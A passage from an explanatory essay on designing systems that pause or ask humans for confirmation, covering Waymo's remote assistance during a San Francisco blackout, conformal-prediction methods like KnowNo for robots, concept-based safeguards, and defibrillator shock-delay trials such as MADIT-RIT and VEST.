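This need not mean accepting more risk at each intersection. Suppose, with invented figures, that one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day, and that the software misreads 1% of working signals as dark and 1% of dark signals as working. When it reads a signal as dark on a normal day, it is right only 9% of the time. The other 91% are working signals that it misread, perhaps because of glare. Treating a red light as a four-way stop could be deadly, so asking a person to confirm is well worth it. If 90% of the signals in the district are dark, the same reading is right 99.9% of the time, and asking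 is almost pointless.

However, this information shows only that the signal is probably off, not whether the intersection is safe to cross. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that treats one of those as a four-way stop may ignore an officer. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall to improve how its cars respond to manual traffic control. The recall followed a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions, but the officer was then briefly obstructed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* does not link that collision to a blackout, but a city without working signals needs many more officers at intersections.

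The remedy is also specific to power cuts. Smoke, flooding or an earthquake could lead hundreds of cars to request confirmation at once. An alert based on all unanswered requests, rather than only those about dead traffic signals, would catch such a surge whatever the cause.

Waymo defends the original practice as caution suited to an early stage of deployment and says it worked in smaller outages. That is plausible, since a small fleet in a small outage produces few requests. But the company did not adapt the practice before its fleet outgrew it, and the same problem could return as the fleet expands. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports a recall of about 4,500 cars in November 2026. At the February ratio of one agent for every 43 cars, 4,500 cars would need about 105 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because software improvements keep reducing requests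 per mile, though it does not publish the rate.

### Who can require a better answer

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. He thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. According to its own timeline, Waymo did so about 55 minutes after requests surged. In the invented queue above, the newest request faces a wait of two and a half minutes after five minutes of overload, so an automatic limit on waiting times could have alerted Waymo much earlier. Koopman is more concerned about an earthquake, in which thousands of stopped robotaxis could block roads that rescuers need.

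During the blackout, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive and asked her to get the cars off the road immediately. She complied, but he said afterwards that the company needed to do better and give the city a direct line of communication, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. At the March hearing, city officials said firefighters and police officers should not have to remove stalled cars. Waymo's representatives agreed and apologised for the disruption. But the city has little power to enforce such demands. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, said there that San Francisco cannot regulate Waymo, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

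Waymo argued in its filing to the state regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rule-making, and noted that its cars had recognised dead signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. The company also told Markey that, over 127 million miles, its cars had been in 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. That is a strong argument for the cars' driving, but crash statistics leave out other harms, such as harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

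Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. His office also plans a bill that would set standards for agents' location and qualifications, network delay and company reporting. His report cites research showing that a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's agents do not steer. In San Francisco, cars waited for minutes because no agent was free, and a limit on transmission time would not have shortened that wait. The reporting rules could do more if they required companies to disclose how long cars wait for an answer in the busiest hour and how often the answer is wrong.

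## Robots that ask for help when several answers look possible

Waymo has not published the rule that determines when its cars send a question, but robotics researchers have published several such rules. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a study by Princeton University and Google DeepMind, describes an influential method called KnowNo for robots that take instructions in everyday language. A language model, a program trained on text to predict the next word, proposes several next actions for the robot. If more than one remains plausible, the robot asks a person for help.

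In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The program then presents the list to the model as a multiple-choice question and records the probability the model gives to each letter. It compares letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

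The letter probabilities can still be badly calibrated, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from examples with known answers.

### From calibration examples to a cut-off

Engineers collect N situations like those the robot will meet and mark the right option in each. They then give each situation a score:

κ = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the right option)

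A high κ means that the model considered the right option unlikely. The engineers sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

k = ⌈(N + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉

where ε is the failure rate they will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. It acts if exactly one option remains and asks otherwise.

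With 99 examples and a 10% error target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.82, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.18. When the plastic bowl gets 0.75 and the metal bowl 0.15, the robot uses the plastic bowl. When they get 0.60 and 0.30, it asks which one the person meant.

The method works because a new situation's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 old ones. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the right option stays on the list. This holds however bad the language model is, but a bad model makes the robot ask more. Ren and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E. The right option stayed on the list in 87% of cases, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of them, compared with 67% for their usual model.

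The rule differs from Chow's, which uses only the probability of the best label. If one option gets 0.40 and the other four get 0.15 each, only the first passes the cut-off of 0.18. The robot acts on it, although its estimated probability of being wrong is 0.60.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration task by its worst step, so that the cut-off covers the whole sequence. This is necessary because each step depends on the ones before. The method's central assumption is that calibration situations and later ones are interchangeable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, still considers this less plausible for sequences.

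### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over situations like those in the calibration set and over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. By the standard formula, if each set has 99 examples, about 1% of sets give a cut-off that keeps the right option less than about 82% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter cut-off, so that the target holds with 99% confidence for the set they had. For a target of 85%, this means aiming for roughly 89%. Labelling the 400 examples took 1.5 to 4 hours.

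The guarantee also holds only if the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, the robot can carry out the action it selects, and the person answers faithfully, which the agent in Austin did not do.

Even when all of this holds, the failure rate among the cases where the robot acts alone can be much higher than ε. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues work this out for a classifier with two labels. A list with both labels always contains the right one, so every failure involves a list with one label or none. If no list is empty, the residual error is

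ε / (the share of lists with a single label)

If ε is 10% and half of the lists have a single label, 20% of the accepted labels can be wrong. If only a fifth have a single label, half can be wrong. An engineer who reads "90% guaranteed" as "wrong one time in ten when the robot acts" could therefore badly underestimate the error rate.

A robot can also meet its overall success target while failing on every rare, dangerous instruction. Suppose 50 of 1,000 instructions are dangerous if misunderstood. A 90% target allows 100 failures, which could include all 50 dangerous instructions while the robot succeeds on almost 95% of the harmless ones. Calibration gives little protection against this because a set of 99 examples would contain only about five dangerous ones, too few to move the 90th smallest score much.

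Engineers could calibrate separately on dangerous instructions with a stricter target, but a 1% target needs at least 99 examples. With fewer, no cut-off is valid, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time. That may be acceptable if dangerous instructions are rare, but the robot must first recognise that an instruction is dangerous.

A changed environment weakens the guarantee too. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a worst-case bound for a related method. Let d be the total variation distance between the robot's errors in calibration and in use, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. The failure rate can then rise from ε to

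ε + (N / (N + 1)) × (2d − d²)

When N is 99, ε is 10% and d is 5%, the bound is almost 20%. A change that barely affects the errors, such as starting farther from obstacles, does little harm.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) measured a loss of this kind in language models that see one another's answers. When all the other models gave the same wrong answer, the list included the right answer only 74% of the time, against a target of 90%. The question had not changed, so a gate that checks only for unusual questions would have missed the problem. If the change is a different mix of known subgroups, a second classifier can estimate each input's subgroup. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proves a guarantee for such a method, but only if that classifier is well calibrated.

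### KnowNo on a table and in a kitchen

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options to a list, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In a simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls after vague instructions such as "a few blocks" or "next to the green bowl". Across 200 trials for each of three kinds of vagueness, KnowNo stayed closest to its 85% target, and at some success rates it needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set.

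They also tried an ensemble, which ran the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counted the answers. It did well at moderate success rates but took 20 times as much computing. In some situations, none of the 20 runs chose the right option, so asking more often could not improve the result beyond a certain point.

Ren and colleagues tested real robots on two tasks, one sorting toy food and the other using a mobile robot in an office kitchen. KnowNo's target success rates were 75% and 85%. They tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation, so the two methods differ mainly in how often the robot asked for help.

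| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help less often than Simple Set for the same quality of plan, but it still asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. In the kitchen, the plans met the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it could not always carry out a correct plan.

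The kitchen robot acted alone in about 33% of the tasks and had the wrong plan in 13%. If it was acting alone every time it had the wrong plan, it would have been wrong in almost 40% of the tasks it did alone, about as often as the robot that never asked for help. The true share is probably lower, because a list of two or three options can also omit the right one, but the totals don't rule out a share that high.

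### Newer robots

Later research keeps KnowNo's mathematics but drops some of its assumptions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) no longer assumes that the robot can do whatever it plans. The robot generates ten possible movements, a learned simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes those outcomes in words. The multiple-choice list then contains things this robot can probably do, plus "none of the above". If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over the arm by remote control, and the robot learns from the correction.

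In a task with a cup and two bins, people intervened in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when disagreement between several trained controllers triggered the request. In a harder task with a block and two holes, the rates were 5%, 6% and 26%, respectively. Each spoken question counted as one step, since answering is easier than steering an arm. The poor result for disagreement matters for stability scores in general, because a robot can grasp a cup in several good ways, so its planned movements may vary a lot even when all of them would succeed.

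Yuan and colleagues tested their conformal lists on only 40 cases per task, so with a measured rate of 85%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

High targets can make the number of questions prohibitive, according to *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), which retrains the language model to account for the cut-off. Training penalises a wrong option that passes the cut-off, but only once the right option passes too, so the model learns to include the right option before it learns to exclude wrong ones. In a simulated grid world, this led to fewer questions than ordinary retraining. *CovNav* (2026) instead reduces the burden on people by having its navigating robot respond to an uncertain list with slower, more careful computation.

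Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate on failed tasks instead of missing options. Their robot arm uses a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A second network predicts how far each movement is from what an expert would do. The robot asks for help when this predicted error exceeds a threshold.

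To choose the threshold, they run a set of calibration tasks with each candidate and count the failures. They accept a candidate only if it fails so few times that this would be very unlikely if its true failure rate were at the limit. For example, with 100 tasks, a limit of 20% and 95% confidence, a single candidate may fail at most 13 times. With ten candidates, each may fail at most nine times, because testing more candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Among the accepted thresholds, they choose the one at which the robot asks the fewest questions.

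They tested three robot models on four groups of simulated tasks and met the target in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception reached 78.9% against a target of 80%. For one of the models, they also compared ways of deciding when to ask, with these averages:

| What triggers a request | Tasks completed | Steps with expert help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (never asks) | 62.8% | 0% |
| Chance | 65.5% | 49.0% |
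| Distance between the camera image and stored examples | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| Spread of the model's own probabilities | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| Predicted error | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Asking at random moments helped little, so most of the gain came from asking at the right moments. A robot can meet its target and still be unreliable. In the group with the longest tasks, the target was 40%, and the same model completed 42.7% with expert help in two thirds of its steps. The expert was another trained program, so the test doesn't show how people would cope with so many requests.

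Liu and colleagues add the expert's corrections to the robot's stored examples, which over time makes the robot succeed more often and ask for help less. Each addition also changes the robot's behaviour, so they recalibrate the threshold with new tasks. Any gate whose classifier is updated needs the same recalibration.

The recent history of an uncertainty score may be a better trigger for asking for help than its current value. *INSIGHT* (2025) trained small networks to predict when a robot of this kind needs help, and the networks predicted this much better from the sequence of uncertainty values than from a single summary score.

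Using a newer language model does not remove the need for a gate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested several OpenAI models on ambiguous instructions for placing pieces. GPT-5 asked by far the most questions. GPT-4.1 and the later GPT-5.5 asked too few to show that they were asking in the right cases.

### A useful question

A robot that asks for help at the right moment can still offer bad options. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) give the example of a person who wants a soda and a robot that offers Coke, Sprite or an apple. By KnowNo's criterion, this would count as a success because the right drink is on the list. They therefore measure how often a robot asks about a clear instruction, how often it is wrong when it acts without asking, and how often its list contains an unsuitable or unsafe option. An unsafe option is a hazard because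 a person answering in a hurry might choose it.

They built a set of 200 safety-critical instructions. Some have only one safe option, such as an order to put a bowl in the microwave when one bowl is metal and the other is plastic. Others have several safe options, and some are clear but unsafe, such as an order to put the metal bowl in the microwave. With an 85% target, KnowNo acted wrongly without asking in one of their published examples and asked needlessly in another. Their own method shows the language model similar past cases with explanations before it scores the options. They found that this improved both success and safety.

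Yuan and colleagues have their model list what the person might mean before it judges the options. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", it considers both a left-handed and a right-handed user. Without this step, the model would pick the right-hand hole with high confidence if all ten planned movements led there. Having the model reason step by step before scoring the options worked worse, and in some tests the robot then asked for help almost every time.

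Designers also have to decide how heavily to penalize questions. *PACT* (2026) scores a robot by dividing its accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question every two steps gets 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.60, while one that never asks and is right 65% of the time gets 0.65. This score may suit a robot that hands someone tools, but when there is a metal bowl in a microwave, it would wrongly favour the less accurate robot that never asks.

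Help may also come from something other than a person. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), models had to find the cause of a robot's failure and could ask a scripted stand-in for a human, which was right 80% of the time. In one version, they could instead read the robot's own sensor data for a fixed penalty. A model that is already more than 80% likely to be right gains nothing by replacing its answer with the stand-in's.

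### Confirming parts of a label

KnowNo asks the person to choose the whole action, whereas the system in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) asks about parts of the evidence. Its classifier estimates whether certain concepts are present in an image, then calculates the label from those estimates. In the paper's illustration, it gives a skin lesion a 70% chance of being dotted and a 30% chance of having irregular blood vessels, which leads to a 62% chance of melanoma. The gate withholds the label because the required probability is 90%. An expert then confirms that the lesion is dotted and that the vessels are regular, which raises the probability to 95%, and the gate releases the label.

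To choose a question, the program estimates how much the answer could change the result:

gain = q × (1 − q) × (f₁ − f₀)²

Here q is the probability that the concept is present, and f₁ and f₀ are the probabilities of the label with and without it. A concept that has a 50% chance of being present and would move the label's probability by 10 percentage points has a gain of 0.0025. A concept that has an 80% chance of being present and would move it by 60 points has a gain of 0.058. The program asks about the second concept, even though the first is more uncertain.

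The table shows coverage when the gate required 95% confidence. The "safeguard" accounts for uncertainty about the concepts, while the plain concept model does not.

| Images | Plain model, no confirmations | Safeguard, no confirmations | Plain model, random confirmations | Safeguard, chosen confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warblers | 17.3% | 74.0% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Flycatchers | 26.9% | 0% | 46.2% | 84.6% |
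| Melanoma | 0% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 52.9% |

The safeguard held every flycatcher image until it received confirmations, which restored coverage to 84.6%. Randomly chosen confirmations would have brought coverage to 63.5%, so choosing which questions to ask added about 21 percentage points.

These results are for a confirmation budget of 20%, which presumably means a fifth of all possible concept checks, since confirming concepts in only a fifth of the images could not raise coverage from 0% to 84.6%. The bird datasets have 112 concepts, so the budget would be about 22 questions per image. One question about the species would be much quicker if an expert were available, but a person who cannot recognise a red-faced cormorant can still see whether a wing is red.

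Joren and colleagues also took the confirmations from the datasets' own labels, so every answer was right. People would make mistakes. A wrong answer about the whole label would directly cause a wrong action, whereas one wrong answer about a concept might not change the label. But several doubtful answers about concepts can still combine to produce a wrong label with high confidence.

The method depends on concepts that capture what matters. When the researchers made the concepts very noisy in an artificial dataset, coverage stayed at 11% or less, even with the confirmations and a looser threshold. On the flycatchers at 90% confidence, an ordinary network without concepts had 82.7% coverage and needed no confirmations, while the safeguard on its own had 36.5% coverage. At 95% confidence, however, the ordinary network accepted none of the images, and it had no concepts for a person to confirm.

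## Defibrillators: waiting, rechecking and asking the patient

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin, senses the heartbeat through a wire and shocks the heart if the rhythm appears lethal. A robot that asks for help can usually stand still until someone answers, but an ICD has little time because the worst rhythms it treats kill within minutes, and the patient may be unconscious before anyone can ask. Researchers have compared waiting times for ICDs in randomised trials with thousands of patients, which provide stronger evidence on how long a gate should hold than any of the vehicle or robot cases.

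### From heartbeats to a label

Ventricular fibrillation is a chaotic quivering of the heart's lower chambers. The heart pumps almost no blood, and the patient dies without a shock. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast but organised rhythm that starts in the same chambers. Some patients faint within seconds, while others hardly notice it. Fast rhythms that start higher in the heart, during exercise or in atrial fibrillation, seldom need a shock, but they can resemble ventricular tachycardia in the signals the device measures.

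According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, the device first checks whether the heart rate has stayed above a programmed limit for a programmed duration. It measures the interval between beats, so 300 milliseconds corresponds to 200 beats per minute. In *Inappropriate ICD Shocks* (2013), Evertz, Trucco and colleagues describe a patient whose device had a fibrillation zone from 200 beats per minute, a tachycardia zone from 171 to 200 and a monitoring-only zone from 120 to 171. It made a diagnosis after 12 intervals in a zone, which takes 3.6 seconds at 200 beats per minute.

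The device then runs other tests for harmless rhythms. It compares the shape of each beat's electrical signal with the patient's normal beat. If at least five of eight beats match well, the rhythm probably started higher in the heart and took the usual path down. A sudden jump in rate suggests ventricular tachycardia, while a gradual rise suggests exercise. Irregular intervals suggest atrial fibrillation. Cardiologists call this last test "stability", but they mean the regularity of the heartbeat, not the stability of the classification. In the device that Evertz and colleagues describe, the shape test does not apply in the fibrillation zone, where wrongly labelling a rhythm harmless could be fatal.

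Defibrillators mostly follow fixed rules, with counts and limits that a doctor can program, and use no learned classifier or confidence score. They test stability by checking whether a fast rhythm persists. One common setting requires 30 of the last 40 intervals between heartbeats to be fast, and a shorter one requires 18 of 24. Both correspond to a frame-agreement score of 0.75, so they differ only in the length of the window. At 200 beats per minute, 30 fast intervals take at least nine seconds and 18 take at least 5.4 seconds.

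### Rechecking while the device charges

An ICD needs several seconds to charge before it can deliver a shock, and it can use that time to take another reading. *A Single Shock During An Episode Of Ventricular Tachycardia* (Jimenez-Lopez, Arias et al., 2012) describes an ICD model that first tries antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small pulses slightly faster than the heartbeat, which can end a tachycardia without a shock. Once charged, the device measures the next five intervals between heartbeats and cancels the shock if four of them are long enough. For the patient in the paper, that meant longer than 410 milliseconds, or slower than about 146 beats per minute.

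The device had correctly labelled the man's heart rhythm of 240 beats per minute, and the pacing restored a normal rhythm. But during the recheck, the device mistook the T wave, the signal of the heart muscle recovering after each beat, for an extra beat. This made two of the intervals look short, so the device could no longer count four long ones out of five, and the man received a shock he did not need.

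Newer models compare the intervals with the tachycardia they have just detected. For this patient, the limit would have been 310 milliseconds instead of 410, so the device would have mistaken fewer miscounted intervals for a continuing tachycardia. Some models also have a separate test for T waves.

Evertz and colleagues report two failures of another manufacturer's model, which cancels the shock after five normal intervals. In one patient, the fast rhythm stopped by itself during charging, but his atrial fibrillation kept the heartbeat irregular and fairly fast. The device counted only four intervals as normal, so it delivered the shock. The other patient, a 40-year-old woman, received six shocks during an episode of about six minutes because her heart rate stayed above 120 beats per minute.

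Both failures came from the slow zone, which was meant only for monitoring and logging. With that zone switched on, the device counted a heartbeat as normal only if the rate was below 120 beats per minute, which made shocks harder to cancel. The manufacturer changed this in later models. Requiring three normal intervals instead of five would also have prevented the man's shock, but it would have slightly raised the risk of leaving a dangerous rhythm untreated.

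### MADIT-RIT: three settings in 1,500 patients

In 2012, Arthur Moss and colleagues published the largest test of a higher threshold and a longer wait. Their trial, MADIT-RIT, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three ICD settings. All the patients had the device as a precaution because they were at risk of a dangerous rhythm. The table gives the delay before treatment for each setting. Treatment could be pacing or a shock.

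| Setting | 170–199 beats per minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The researchers followed the patients for an average of 1.4 years. They report hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups, so a ratio of 0.21 means a rate 79% lower than with the conventional setting. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

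| Event | High-rate setting | Delayed setting |
|---|---|---|
| First inappropriate treatment | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| Death from any cause | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

Both settings prevented at least three quarters of the false triggers by this measure. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026), a review of the evidence on defibrillators, reports that fainting did not increase. Above 200 beats per minute, the high-rate setting waited only 1.5 seconds longer than the conventional one, so most of its benefit probably came from leaving slower rhythms untreated.

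The reduction in deaths is less certain. For the delayed setting, the confidence interval just includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* reports 71 deaths across all three groups, a small number for a comparison. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the results hypothesis generating.

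Fewer shocks may explain the lower mortality, but the evidence is mixed. Patients who received an appropriate shock, one for a real ventricular rhythm, had about six times the risk of death. This does not prove that the shocks caused the deaths, because a failing heart is more likely both to develop such rhythms and to stop. The same analysis found that patients with the conventional setting had twice the risk of those with the high-rate setting, apparently even after allowing for the treatments they received. If so, the settings affected survival in some other way or part of the difference was chance. The American College of Cardiology suspected that pacing might also be harmful, but the later analysis found no link between appropriate pacing and worse outcomes.

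### Other trials and the current advice

PREPARE, an earlier study of 700 patients, found a similar pattern. With a longer detection time and other cautious settings, 9% of patients received a shock in the first year, compared with 17% under older settings. However, the comparison patients came from previous trials, as *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients* explains, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

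ADVANCE III avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,902 patients to a window of either 18 of 24 intervals or 30 of 40. De Sensi and colleagues report that the longer window cut treatments by 37% with no increase in fainting or deaths. The reduction was clearer for pacing than for total shocks. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023) reports that an even longer delay in a later study was safe and prevented unnecessary treatment in 10% of patients.

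Some doctors have raised the rate limit further. *The Defibrillation Conundrum*, a review of how shocks injure heart muscle, describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats per minute. Each year, 2% of patients received inappropriate treatment, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the setting. The registry had no randomised comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than MADIT-RIT.

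Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, concluded from MADIT-RIT that, as a general rule, doctors should wait for certainty before treating and accept that the device will then miss some important rhythms. Stuart quotes his editorial in *AHA*, a conference report. Wilkoff later helped write the 2015 international guidance that turns the trial results into settings for each manufacturer's devices. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues revised it in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (2020).

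The revision followed reports of patients who came to harm with the recommended settings. Stiles and colleagues adjusted some settings to reduce such cases but point out a bias in the reports. When an ICD fails to treat a lethal rhythm, it records the event in detail, whereas patients who are spared an unnecessary shock never know it. Stiles and colleagues therefore give randomised trials and large registries more weight than individual cases. The same bias could affect any gate whose settings engineers revise after accidents, because the record of an accident is much more vivid than a count of avoided false triggers.

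### Why a longer wait helped

Many dangerous-looking rhythms end by themselves. About 35% of ventricular tachycardia episodes do, according to a figure cited by Noordman and colleagues. In one example from *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator*, an external device was programmed to wait one minute after detecting ventricular tachycardia. The tachycardia stopped after 24 seconds, and the device cancelled the shock.

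Let s be the share of episodes that end during the wait, H the harm of an unneeded shock and D the extra harm when a needed shock comes late. Waiting is better when

s × H > (1 − s) × D

If s is 0.35, waiting does less harm when D is below about 0.54 × H. Harmless rhythms that the device mislabels strengthen the case for waiting, because they never need a shock.

Unneeded shocks are painful and frightening, and they can set off a dangerous rhythm themselves. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* reports that inappropriate shocks were associated with a doubled risk of death in one trial. It also cites a study in which repeated shocks triggered by atrial fibrillation were associated with a worse outlook, while shocks caused by a faulty wire were not. This suggests that part of the extra risk comes from the underlying heart disease.

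The harm of waiting depends heavily on the heart rhythm. A patient who is awake at 180 beats per minute may come to little harm in a minute, but in fibrillation every second without circulation matters. MADIT-RIT's delayed setting followed this pattern, shortening the wait from 60 seconds to 2.5 as the heart rate rose. Uber's one-second hold, by contrast, delayed only emergency braking, where waiting is most harmful.

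Heart rate is only a rough guide to how long a defibrillator can wait. Noordman and colleagues note that some patients tolerate a rhythm that would make others collapse, depending on how well the heart pumps and what the person is doing. Blood pressure would be a better guide, and so would asking the patient.

### A vest that the wearer can stop

Doctors prescribe a wearable defibrillator to people whose risk of cardiac arrest may be temporary, for instance in the months after a heart attack. Zoll's LifeVest, the most widely studied model, reads the heartbeat through electrodes on the skin, which pick up more interference than a wire in the heart.

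When the vest detects a possible lethal rhythm, it vibrates, then sounds a siren and plays a spoken warning to bystanders. The wearer can hold off the shock by pressing two buttons together. If nobody presses them and the rhythm continues, the vest delivers the shock. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Dang, Lacour and colleagues, 2024) describes typical settings at a Berlin hospital, where the vest waited 60 seconds for heart rates above 150 to 160 beats per minute and 25 seconds for rates above 200 to 210.

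This default works because a missing answer is evidence of fibrillation. Fibrillation cuts off the brain's blood supply, so the patient soon cannot press the buttons. Pressing them shows that the heart is still pumping enough blood to keep the patient awake, which the electrodes cannot measure. By contrast, when a Waymo car got no answer during the blackout, the lack of an answer showed only that the agents were busy.

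Suppose, with invented figures, that one alarm in 100 comes from a lethal rhythm, that those patients never respond, and that 5% of the others miss the alarm, perhaps because they are asleep. About 17% of the patients who don't respond then have a lethal rhythm. Most non-responders don't need a shock, but giving one is still the better choice if a needless shock is less than about a fifth as harmful as untreated fibrillation, which is an easy condition to meet because untreated fibrillation is fatal.

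The default fails if someone else presses the buttons. A bystander who wants to silence the siren could cancel the shock for an unconscious patient. Requiring two buttons at once makes an accidental press less likely, but it does not identify who is pressing. A confused or frightened patient could also hold off a needed shock.

A patient can be awake and still have a dangerous rhythm. De Sensi and colleagues describe a European registry in which 22 patients held off 47 shocks. In 24 of the 47 episodes, the rhythm was sustained ventricular tachycardia. The vest had labelled it correctly, and the patients had tolerated it long enough to respond. Tachycardia that a patient tolerates can later become fibrillation, so the device has to keep checking the rhythm after the patient responds.

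Noordman and colleagues propose adding such checks to implanted defibrillators (ICDs), but nobody has tested the proposal yet. Before giving a shock or pacing, the ICD would send an alert to the patient's phone or watch, and it would treat the rhythm if the patient did not respond. If the patient did respond, the alert would repeat every ten seconds for the first minute, every minute for the next nine and every five minutes for another hour. One long episode would produce about 27 alerts, though a blood-pressure sensor could replace many of them. Above a certain heart rate, the device could treat the rhythm regardless of the patient's response.

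If the phone is in another room, the patient gets the same treatment an ICD gives today. An alarm could distract a driver, however, and the proposal would expose a lifesaving device to hackers. Noordman and colleagues also worry that a hostile bystander could force the patient's finger onto the screen, and they suggest voice recognition as a safeguard. But an awake patient who cannot speak clearly might then be unable to stop a needless shock.

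### VEST: a vest that many people stopped wearing

*Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues, 2018) reports the only randomised trial of the vest so far. The trial, called VEST, included 2,302 people who had just had a heart attack and whose hearts pumped at most 35% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. The researchers gave 1,524 of them a vest and the usual medicines, and 778 the medicines alone, and followed them for about 90 days. Zoll was the trial's only funder after 2011 but had no role in its design or analysis.

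| Outcome | Vest | No vest | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from an abnormal rhythm, or sudden death | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.67 (0.37–1.21) |
| Death from any cause | 3.1% | 4.9% | 0.64 (0.43–0.98) |

The first row shows the main outcome. Its interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the vest prevents these deaths. The researchers caution that the difference in total deaths, though it looks clearer, may be due to chance because they tested several outcomes.

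In the vest group, 20 people (1.3%) received an appropriate shock and nine (0.6%) an inappropriate one. The shocks ended the dangerous rhythm in all 20, but six of them died within the 90 days. De Sensi and colleagues point to a similar pattern in DINAMIT, an earlier trial of ICDs implanted soon after a heart attack. Abnormal rhythms killed 12 people with an ICD and 29 without one, but total deaths were almost the same in both groups. Counting appropriate shocks therefore overstates how many lives a defibrillator saves.

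Another 69 people in the vest group held off shocks with the buttons. Three of them received an appropriate shock within a few minutes and died, and a fourth died 12 hours after an appropriate shock. Earlier shocks might have saved some of these four, but this is uncertain because other people died after prompt shocks.

Of the 48 people in the vest group who died, only 12 were wearing the vest at the time. The median wearing time was 18 hours a day, but De Sensi and colleagues explain that this figure counts days without the vest as zero. People who were still using the vest wore it for about 23 hours a day, and the median fell because more people stopped using it.

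The much lower death rates while people wore the vest are a misleading measure of its benefit. Per 100 person-months, Olgin and colleagues counted 0.37 deaths from abnormal rhythms with the vest on and 0.86 with it off. For all causes, the rates were 0.50 and 1.91. The rates for all other deaths were therefore 0.13 and 1.05, an eightfold difference in deaths that a defibrillator mostly cannot prevent. This difference probably arose because people who kept the vest on were healthier or took better care of themselves, and because some people took it off when they became seriously ill.

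### False alarms

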